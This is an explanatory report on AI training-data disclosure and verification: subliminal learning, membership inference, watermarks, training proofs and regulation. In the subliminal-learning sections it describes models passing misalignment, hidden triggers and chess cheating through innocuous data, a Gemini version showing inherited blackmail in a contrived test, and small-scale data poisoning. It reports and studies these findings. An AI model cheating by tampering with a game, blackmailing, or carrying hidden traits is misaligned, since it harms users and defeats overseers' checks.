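Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the hidden kind of transfer in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. The researchers gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait by fine-tuning it or by using a system prompt, an instruction placed before each conversation. In one case, the prompt was that the model loved owls and thought about them all the time. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers removed any reply that referred to the trait and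 fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest.

The student then answered questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that students of the teacher that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained another student on numbers from a copy without the trait. In their tests on a Qwen model, they also tried numbers from teachers that preferred other animals. For all but one or two of the animals, these numbers had almost no effect on the preference.

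The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. A teacher fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on its misalignment through numbers too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

The teacher and student had to come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that numbers written by GPT-4.1 didn't pass the love of owls to a Qwen model.

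### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation explains much of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights (parameters), and giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by Δ, a list with one small number for each weight. Let J be a table of how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ.

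Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink that difference. If the error is half the squared difference, one small training step moves the student by

ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ, weight by weight, and add up the results:

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Whatever the data is about, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless JΔ is zero, in which case it doesn't move.

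If a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and Δ = (3, −1), then JΔ = 3 − 2 = 1. With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, 0.2). Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of the step with Δ is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive. The squared distance between the student and the teacher falls from 10 to 9.85.

Moving closer to the teacher's weights is guaranteed to give the student the trait only if the teacher also got its trait in one small training step. In that case, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so a small student step whose product with Δ is positive also strengthens the trait slightly.

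If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, most of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to Δ, so imitating the teacher need not move the student toward the trait.

### Where the derivation stops applying

The proof covers only one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that J changes as the weights change. If the teacher has moved far from its starting weights, many changes to the student's weights can produce similar outputs, so the student can learn to match the data without picking up the trait.

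In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied training over many steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare, meaningless ones. The teacher learned to read digits using the ten, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still read 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit reading 78% of the time. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed that way, the student copied the spare outputs just as well but read digits no better than chance.

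The data still affects how much a model passes on. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that random noise works better than real images in this experiment because it exercises more of the network. They also argue that part of the alignment survives over many steps.

The derivation doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where a system prompt changed the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training data, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Traits that a steering vector couldn't produce,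 such as a preference for frogs or giraffes, didn't transfer. Different models represent the same idea in different ways, which would explain why a vector that means "owls" in one model is meaningless in another.

### Replications and exceptions

Other groups have reproduced the effect many times, including with traits more worrying than a favourite animal. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and extended it to politicians. Gisler and colleagues had the teacher paraphrase ordinary sentences instead of writing numbers. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills, hidden triggers and cheating could be passed on.

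| Trait | Data the student saw | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming Donald Trump (van der Weijden and colleagues) | Numbers | 78% of answers | 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers |
| Preferring dolphins (Gisler and colleagues) | Paraphrases of unrelated sentences | 19 points higher | Student of a teacher with no preference |
| Counting letters (Dubiński and colleagues) | Answers to general requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
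| Answering in French when a prompt contains a woman's name (Dubiński and colleagues) | Numbers | 23.5% of such prompts | 0% for prompts with men's names |
| Cheating at chess (Dubiński and colleagues) | Numbers | 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The paraphrasing result is the most relevant to developers' work, since they rewrite so many web pages. Gisler and colleagues had another model score each paraphrase for faithfulness and kept only those above 0.95 out of 1. Moonshot similarly checks that a rewrite keeps its source's meaning, but this experiment suggests that such a check wouldn't stop the transfer. When a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies", its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and it was not significant for owls.

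In the chess experiment, the model could beat a strong chess program only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. After training on a teacher's number lists, which contained no chess, the student tampered far more often.

Students in these experiments nearly always had a weaker version of the trait than their teachers. They learned more when they trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token instead of only the tokens it chose. In their hardest test, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. Predictions from a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38%, while those from a student trained on the text alone explained none.

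The effect is also fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, a Mistral model, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues got the same result with three models. If that holds generally, the risk is lower for developers that train all of a model's weights. But Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works.

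Nief and colleagues also found that a trait could stay hidden when the test differed from the training. One Qwen student chose wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 13% of the time without a system prompt. Someone who tested it only without the prompt would have seen little difference from the original model's 9%.

Two results complicate the link between transfer and a shared starting point. In 2025 Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different base models through written answers, but Gisler and colleagues note that hints of the trait remained in that text despite filtering. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's stated favourite animal without a teacher model. They calculated which truly random numbers would push the model towards a chosen animal, then left some of those that pushed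 the other way out of the training data. Their results are preliminary, and the numbers that worked varied from model to model.

### What subliminal learning means for disclosure

Access to the data may not be enough to find a hidden trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher model with a preference from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A better classifier might find the difference, but a person reading the lists would be unlikely to.

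Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that generated it for unwanted traits. Naming that model is therefore useful for safety as well as for the competition purposes the European Commission had in mind. If researchers discover that a model has a dangerous trait, they need to know which other models learned from its output.

They also need to know whether the models that wrote the data share starting weights with the model trained on it. NVIDIA's Nemotron models were trained on a lot of text written by Qwen models. If NVIDIA trained them from scratch, that text is unlikely to pass on a trait in this hidden way. OpenAI made both GPT-6 Astra and the models that wrote data for it, but the same may be true of them if OpenAI trained each from its own starting weights.

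Different names don't rule it out either. Blank and colleagues tested two versions of Olmo 3, one built for following instructions and one for reasoning, and found that a trait's steering vector from either model helped predict text written by the other. Under the EU template, providers name the generators that are on the market, but they don't have to say whether the new model shares a starting point with any of them.

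A developer's own unreleased models deserve the most attention. NVIDIA used specialist teacher models to guide Nemotron 3 Ultra on every token it wrote. If NVIDIA built those teachers from the same starting weights as the main model, the shared weights and detailed numerical guidance match the conditions that favour transfer in the experiments. Even then, the teachers could have passed on a harmful trait only if they had one. But outsiders know least about such models, because the template requires only general information about generators that aren't on the market.

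Developers can also try to block the transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in each response or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without knowing the trait in advance or making the student worse at its task. The paper tested animal preferences in eight new tasks, and the strength of transfer varied widely. When the teacher wrote summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

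Some inherited traits are easier to see but still hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines three "hereditary traits" that appeared in a version of Gemini after supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Filtering out the examples that displayed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly poorly. A developer could therefore truthfully disclose that it had filtered its data for a bad behaviour even though the model still showed it.

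### Memorised text in generated data

A generator can also pass on the exact words it learned from. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2 could reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, some containing people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. If a model does this while writing training data, the next model may memorise the same passage.

A model can repeat a page that its developer never collected. Suppose a newspaper blocks a company's crawler, but the company trains on text from another model that memorised one of the newspaper's articles. The company could truthfully report that it respected the opt-out, but its model could still repeat the article. The company's disclosure would name the other model at most, so the newspaper would have to look for its site in that model's training-data summary.

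Even a very low rate of copying could matter in a collection of 3 billion generated texts. If one text in 100,000 contained a memorised passage, the collection would include 30,000 such texts. This rate is an assumption, and the real one would depend on the generator, the prompt and how often the passage appeared in the generator's training data.

A developer that trains on text from another developer's model can search that text for copies of documents it holds itself, but usually not for copies of documents that only the other developer holds. Rewriting helps with copyright more than with privacy, because a faithful paraphrase changes the author's sentences but keeps details such as a person's address or illness. If paraphrases are scored for faithfulness, versions that keep these details would score higher.

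Neither disclosure law requires developers to say whether they checked their synthetic data for memorised text. AB 2013 requires them to say whether the datasets include personal information, and a developer that answers "no" because a model wrote all the data could be wrong.

### Loss of variety over generations

In model collapse, each generation of models loses some variety and accuracy, and rare material disappears first. Suppose one page in 10,000 describes a particular rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new pages. The chance that none of them describes the disease is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on the new pages can't learn about the disease, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

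Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the source of the jackrabbit example that California legislators read. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text became steadily worse, but the decline was minor when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

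Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In a simple mathematical model, if each generated dataset replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of training rounds. If each new dataset is added to the earlier ones, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times (π²/6) its first-round level. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly.

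This reply deals with the most alarming version of the problem, but it assumes that the collection keeps growing. A developer with limited computing power has to choose what to train on, and if it chooses more generated text each time, the human share of the training data shrinks even though the human text still exists.

Later evidence gives little reason to expect a general collapse. The study described earlier, which covered more than 1,000 models, found only mixed signs of it. OpenAI has used several generations of its models to write data for their successors, which have become more capable. Developers also filter generated text, and for mathematics and code they can discard wrong answers, a step missing from the simplest experiments on collapse.

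High scores on mathematics and coding tests don't rule out a loss of variety elsewhere. Microsoft's experimental model trained only on synthetic data, for example, was weak on general knowledge. The risk is probably greatest for small languages and obscure subjects, which have little human text and no automatic way to check new text. To judge the risk, a reader would need to know how much of that human text a developer kept, which a "yes" to the question about synthetic data doesn't reveal.

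### How synthetic data can lower risk

Synthetic data can replace sensitive data, and a model can't leak records that weren't in its training data. For example, a hospital can train a model on invented patient records, and a company can simulate customer conversations instead of using private messages.

How well synthetic data protects patients depends on how the developer made it. A generator trained on real patient records may reproduce one of them, particularly if it belongs to someone with an unusual combination of illnesses. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding a measured amount of randomness during training. In its basic form, it guarantees that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 10% when ε = 0.1. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the data less accurate, and rare groups usually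 lose the most accuracy.

Developers also use synthetic data to teach safer behaviour. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model use a list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests. They trained the model on the improved answers, so people did not have to write or read thousands of harmful examples.

The documents don't have to be conversations. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents intended to give it particular traits and values. A commenter on the post worries that a model might keep describing itself as well behaved while doing something harmful, and proposes adding such documents during heavy reinforcement learning to see whether their effects last. That would be a more demanding test than asking the model about its values.

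Synthetic data meant to make a model safer may not do so, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their false biology documents. Disclosing the purpose of each synthetic dataset would help readers distinguish safety training from exercises for a programming test, but they still wouldn't know whether the safety training had worked.

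## Can anyone check that a disclosure is true?

A disclosure can be false because the developer named data it never used or left out data it did use. Named data is easier to check. If a developer says it trained on Common Crawl, an outsider can take pages from that archive and test whether the model predicts their text unusually well. Someone looking for omissions has to guess what might be missing. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that it is very difficult to verify that a developer reported everything unless the tester knows which data to test for.

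Testing many guesses also produces many false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests a model for 10,000 datasets that the developer didn't name, using a test that wrongly reports a match 1% of the time. Even if the developer left nothing out, the regulator would get about 100 false matches. A test that finds no match doesn't prove that the disclosure is complete either, because an omitted dataset may have affected the model too little for the test to detect.

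Many facts in a summary leave no trace in the model, so nobody can learn from its answers whether the developer paid for a licence or when it collected a page. Shen and colleagues add that the general figures AB 2013 requires are too broad to verify from the model alone.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to test whether a text was in its training data. Training on a text raises the probabilities that a model gives to its tokens. The simplest test averages the log probabilities of a text's tokens and flags texts with a high average. But a model also gives high probabilities to predictable texts, such as standard legal notices. Stronger tests compare the model with a reference model that wasn't trained on the text. If both give the text high probabilities, it is probably just predictable.

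Researchers usually report a score called AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of Allen Institute for AI models whose training data is public. The best methods averaged 0.68.

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for membership inference methods. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, explain that those studies compared older documents with documents written after the model's training ended, so the methods may have detected the difference in age. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups for vocabulary, and for date and quality where they could. When they deliberately mismatched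 the groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether better methods could detect if a text was in a model's training data. They trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each test. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained on each text once. It rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model's training made two passes over half the data, so repetition makes a text easier to detect. No outsider could afford to train 128 reference models the size of GPT-6 Astra.

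The most careful measurement so far is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The team repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the smallest OLMo 2 model, using the Allen Institute's recipe and data order. They added one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents to the training data, choosing by coin flip. The institute's own model, trained without the added documents, served as an almost ideal reference.

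In 4,832 of the pairs, the documents were new to the model and the inserted one appeared once. Training raised the inserted document's probability more than its partner's in 85% of these pairs, and the AUC was 0.767. Someone who accuses a developer needs a test with few false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused documents, this test caught 3.8% of the used ones, and a refined version caught 8.8%. Without a reference model, the best AUC was 0.566.

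These rates are far too poor for screening. If a writers' association checked 100,000 documents, 200 of which the developer had used, the basic test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998.

A collection is easier to detect than a single document because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, they needed 87. A newspaper has thousands of articles, so this is the more promising approach for publishers. But it would also need similar articles that the developer certainly didn't use and a close reference model, which nobody outside OpenAI has for GPT-6 Astra.

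A badly matched comparison can give a false result even with a large collection. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on scientific papers, it also assigned higher probability to similar papers they had left out. This increase was nearly twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper. A publisher who ignored this increase could conclude that a developer had used its papers when the developer had only used similar ones.

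The trace a document leaves also depends on how the developer trains the model. Papers that appeared eight times were caught 79% of the time at the 1% false-alarm rate, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Documents inserted early in the training stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by its end. Post-training left 89% of the average effect intact.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such test can be good evidence against a commercial model. The accuser has to show that the model would be very unlikely to produce the same test result if the developer hadn't used the text. The only direct way to check this is to retrain the model without the text, which requires the developer's data, methods and computers. Comparing published articles with unpublished drafts isn't a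 fair substitute, because other people quote and discuss an article once it is published, so a model may know its contents without having trained on it.

I find no answer to this argument in the later experiments. Banaei and colleagues could measure their false-alarm rate because they controlled the training run, and an accuser doesn't have that control.

### Planted text

Publishers can get around this problem if they prepare before they publish. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. A model that never saw the article has no reason to prefer its number to any other. If the model ranks the true number among its 1,000 favourites out of a billion possible ones, the chance of a coincidence is at most

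1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = one in a million

The publisher can calculate this without knowing anything about the developer's data, because the publisher made the random choice itself.

A developer can easily delete stray numbers, so later methods hide the marker in ordinary prose. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a language model write several versions of each document, with a different secret key slightly shifting the word choice in each. The owner publishes one version of each document, keeps the rest private, and later checks whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones.

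To test the method, researchers marked the questions from four standard AI tests and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a collection that contained each question once. Each test made up less than 0.001% of the data. The weakest of the four results would arise by chance about once in 1,400 tries, and the strongest about once in 150,000. Ordinary membership inference did no better than guessing on the same material. The method produced no false positives on models that hadn't seen the questions. It suits exam questions better than novels because it requires publishing a machine's paraphrase of the text, which few novelists would accept.

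Both methods need the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, which many companies don't reveal. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) plant invented facts instead, so that anyone can test for them by asking the model questions. One example is "Heritage Pie", a dessert from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya. Because each document describes the pie in different words, the deduplication filters they tried didn't catch the documents. The watermark also survived fine-tuning. But with a small model, it took about 256 such documents among 100 million tokens to get a statistically significant result, and the signal weakened as the researchers added more ordinary data. A newspaper using this method would also have to publish false information.

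*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, a 2026 paper, reports a watermark that can be detected from a model's answers alone, with a proven limit on false alarms. Its experiments cover fine-tuning, where a dataset makes up a much larger share of the training data than in pre-training.

Only the owner who planted text in a work can use it to detect an omission from a disclosure, and this method doesn't work for the decades of articles and books that are already online.

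### Searching the training data

When the training data is available, people can search it directly instead of inferring its contents from probabilities. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the complete training data of three OLMo models. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool's developers sorted the text in advance by what follows each position, somewhat like a dictionary, so a computer can jump to a phrase instead of reading everything. The tool finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones, and shows up to ten source documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

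A match shows that the words are in the data, but the model may have learned them elsewhere. The tool also depends on the developer to supply all the data. A regulator who received an incomplete copy would find no matches for whatever the developer had removed.

People without access to the data often use a simpler test. They give the model the start of a passage and see whether it continues word for word, because a long, unusual passage seems impossible to produce by chance. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable this test is. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages.

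Most of these passages still had near-copies or shorter fragments in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. They then showed that someone could exploit the gap by fine-tuning a model on fragments until it completed a text that never appeared whole in the data.

When a model completes a text word for word, that is good evidence that it learned from the text or something close to it, but weaker evidence that a particular copy was in its training data. A developer could also truthfully state that a search of the training data for an article found no match, even though its model can recite the article.

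### Logs and proofs of training

A developer could instead keep records that let an inspector check the training run itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose the following procedure:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.
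3. Afterwards, it gives the inspector the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The inspector repeats a few short segments of training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.
5. For the other segments, the inspector checks whether the model had just become unusually good at predicting the data it supposedly trained on.

The last step works because a model briefly memorizes recent training data especially well. If the developer secretly skipped much of the listed data, the expected jump in memorization will be missing. The commitment in the first step makes it harder to invent a false training history that ends in the right model. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for training.

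This approach can reveal a large omission without anyone guessing what the developer left out, because the listed data alone won't reproduce the checkpoints. But Choi and colleagues concede that an efficient check is nearly certain to miss a lie about a few data points. It would probably miss the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a fault in a model. The inspector also has to see the data and the weights, so the developer must trust the inspector with its most valuable secrets.

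Cryptographers hope to remove the need for that trust with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify that a calculation is correct without seeing its inputs. But these proofs are very slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a fairly small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 23,852 steps in the OLMo 2 stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated would take about eight months, and each step of a language model would take far longer to prove than a step of that network.

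Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a model's test score instead. The developer locks in the finished model, the inspector chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts they measured took 131 seconds. The proof could support a claim about the model's abilities, but it doesn't show which data the developer used. *ZKPROV* (2025) comes closer to the purpose of disclosure by linking a model's answers to a dataset that an authority, such as a hospital, has certified. But proof that a developer used a certified dataset doesn't rule out that it used others.

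### Checks on synthetic data

Synthetic data weakens most of these methods because a generator model changes the words they look for. If Qwen rewrites a newspaper article and NVIDIA trains on the result, a search for the newspaper's sentences will find nothing. Even small changes can make the source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but for snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke up the matching passage.

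A random number or a hidden pattern in word choice probably wouldn't survive a rewrite either, but meaning survives better. The invented facts about Heritage Pie should still be there after a faithful paraphrase. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tested planted text that steers a model towards particular topics, and reports an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing.

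Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because the model's own attempts become training data, and a developer can't commit to them before the model makes them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the procedure from Choi and colleagues doesn't work when the data isn't fully known before training.

Synthetic data makes one new kind of check possible, because the owner of a generator model can watermark everything it writes. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each word is generated, and the generator slightly favours the green ones. Tom Sander and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model fine-tuned on such text also tends to favour the green words. They could detect this with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of error when only 5% of the training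 text was watermarked.

If half of all possible words are green, n words from a model that never saw the watermark should include about n/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Suppose a suspect model writes 10,000 words and 5,200 are green. No reader would notice the difference between 50% and 52%, but the excess of 200 words is 4 standard deviations, since √n/2 is 50. Chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about once in 30,000 tries.

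*Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports that a similar method works from a model's answers alone. The signal was clear when about half of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, and it remained after further training on a lot of unmarked text. It was weaker for short or predictable answers, which leave little choice of words.

A developer that wants to hide its source can defeat a watermark in two ways, as Leyi Pan and colleagues showed in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). It can remove the watermark before training with targeted paraphrasing, or cancel its effect afterwards by correcting the finished model's word choices. Watermarks are therefore better at catching careless copying than determined copying. They also can't trace text that a generator wrote before its owner began watermarking.

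Without a watermark, distillation is harder to prove. A model's claim to be ChatGPT is poor evidence, since it can learn the phrase "I am ChatGPT" from chatbot answers on the web. Style is more informative. In 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell which of five chatbots had written a text 97% of the time. But recognising a chatbot's own writing is easier than recognising its influence on another model. Somin Wadhwa and colleagues tried to identify a model's teacher from a list of candidates the same year, and found shared grammatical patterns more useful than shared phrases, which were unreliable. If the real teacher isn't on the list, any candidate such a method picks will be wrong.

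The owner of the copied model may have better evidence in its own records. Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, for example, concerned traffic from accounts on Anthropic's service. Such records can show that someone collected millions of answers, but not which model they trained on those answers.

### Regulators, courts and insiders

People with access to a company's files can check things that can't be learned by testing its model. In the EU, this is mainly the AI Office's job. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, and to examine a model directly if those aren't enough. It can request access to source code and appoint independent experts. The AI Act's article on examining models doesn't mention training datasets, so the office may have to rely on its broader power to request information if it wants to search one.

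So far these powers have produced requests for information, but no published finding that a summary was false.

Courts have given outsiders much more access to training data. Shen and colleagues mention an American ruling that let data owners inspect a developer's training data. In the lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers, OpenAI provided computers on which the publishers' lawyers spent more than 150 hours searching its datasets. In November 2024, the file names and folder structure disappeared from one of the drives, so the recovered results could not be used to trace where OpenAI had used the publishers' articles. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the publishers had requested.

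In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. As Kochetkov explains, the court held in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The outcome depended on where Anthropic got its copies, which a membership test couldn't have shown because a pirated book and a purchased one contain the same words.

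Inspection through the courts is slow and expensive, and it usually covers only the works of the people who sued. Much of the evidence stays confidential, and a settlement can end the search before the public learns the results. Rewritten data will make inspection even harder. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector without technical training might search only for exact strings and miss paraphrases and translations.

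Insiders could tell an inspector where to look, since they may know what a company left out. The best-known example is Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped gather its training data. In October 2024, he told The New York Times that he believed the company's use of copyrighted material broke the law. He made a legal argument and didn't publish a list of datasets, but the newspaper's lawyers soon named him as someone whose files they wanted searched.

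## Which kinds of disclosure would tell regulators and the public more?

Even if a developer fills in the EU template completely and truthfully, a novelist still might not know whether the developer trained on her book. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask who AI companies' reports are for and which decisions they should inform. Shen and colleagues had worked through these questions for training data earlier, in January 2026.

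### Descriptions, answers and access

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what an outsider gets:

| Level | What the outsider gets |
|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data, such as its size, sources and cleaning, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material |
| 1b. Supply chain information | How the developer obtained the data, including consent, licences, contracts, suppliers and the people who labelled it |
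| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a particular item is in the data |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples, some of the datasets, or the prompts that generated them |
| 2c. Full access | All the data for at least one stage of training or testing |

The EU and California mostly require developers to describe their training data. The main exception is the EU's rule that developers link to the large public datasets they used, which anyone can then download.

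Shen and colleagues matched each purpose of disclosure with the lowest level of disclosure that would serve it. They call the difference between that level and the legal requirement the specification gap. For example, AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include personal information. A Californian who wants to know whether the datasets include her own name and likeness needs membership access, as does a novelist asking about her book.

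A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic model's data represents its patients needs a large random sample or the full data. Suppose 2% of the training records come from children. A random sample of 2,000 records would contain about 40 of these, enough to estimate the true share at between roughly 1.4% and 2.6%. Neither law requires a developer to provide a sample, and the hospital could not use a hand-picked one to check this.

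A safety evaluator checking whether a test question was in the training data also needs membership access. The EU template doesn't cover this.

Full access to the training data would answer more questions than any description of it. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) argues that such access makes research easier to reproduce and helps smaller companies compete. But a developer that published everything would republish other people's books and private information and reveal its own trade secrets. Even then, outsiders wouldn't see its contracts and often couldn't trace synthetic text to its seed data.

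### The record of food labels

Supporters of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues examine the comparison and find that US food labels have worked badly. They use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone makes them disclose accurately.

Their figures come from the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture still gave up verifying labels this way. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Consumers have no right to sue under federal law, so competitors do some of the policing. For example, the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims while regulators were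 investigating POM's own health claims.

Training data is harder to check than food in one way, because the FDA can buy a carton of juice and test it. But the AI Office has fewer than a hundred known summaries to read, compared with the hundreds of thousands of claims the FDA faces, so it could check every summary for missing fields.

An accurate disclosure can also fail because nobody can act on it, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. A former FDA commissioner complained that decoding a food label took the skills of a Talmudic scholar. American home buyers faced 50 different loan disclosure forms, which did little to stop predatory lending. After food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, since a company runs less risk by declaring too much than too little. AI developers can similarly protect themselves by writing that their data "may" include copyrighted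 works.

When US food makers had to list trans fat on labels from 2006, many changed their recipes. Shoppers only had to check one number and could easily buy a different biscuit. But people who object to training on copyrighted text may find that every good AI model was trained on it. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing detailed disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else.

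### Confidential documentation

The EU already requires a fuller account of training data than the public summary, but only regulators can see it. Annex XI of the AI Act lists technical documentation that developers must keep and give to the AI Office on request. This documentation must cover the data's type and origin, the number of data points, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias.

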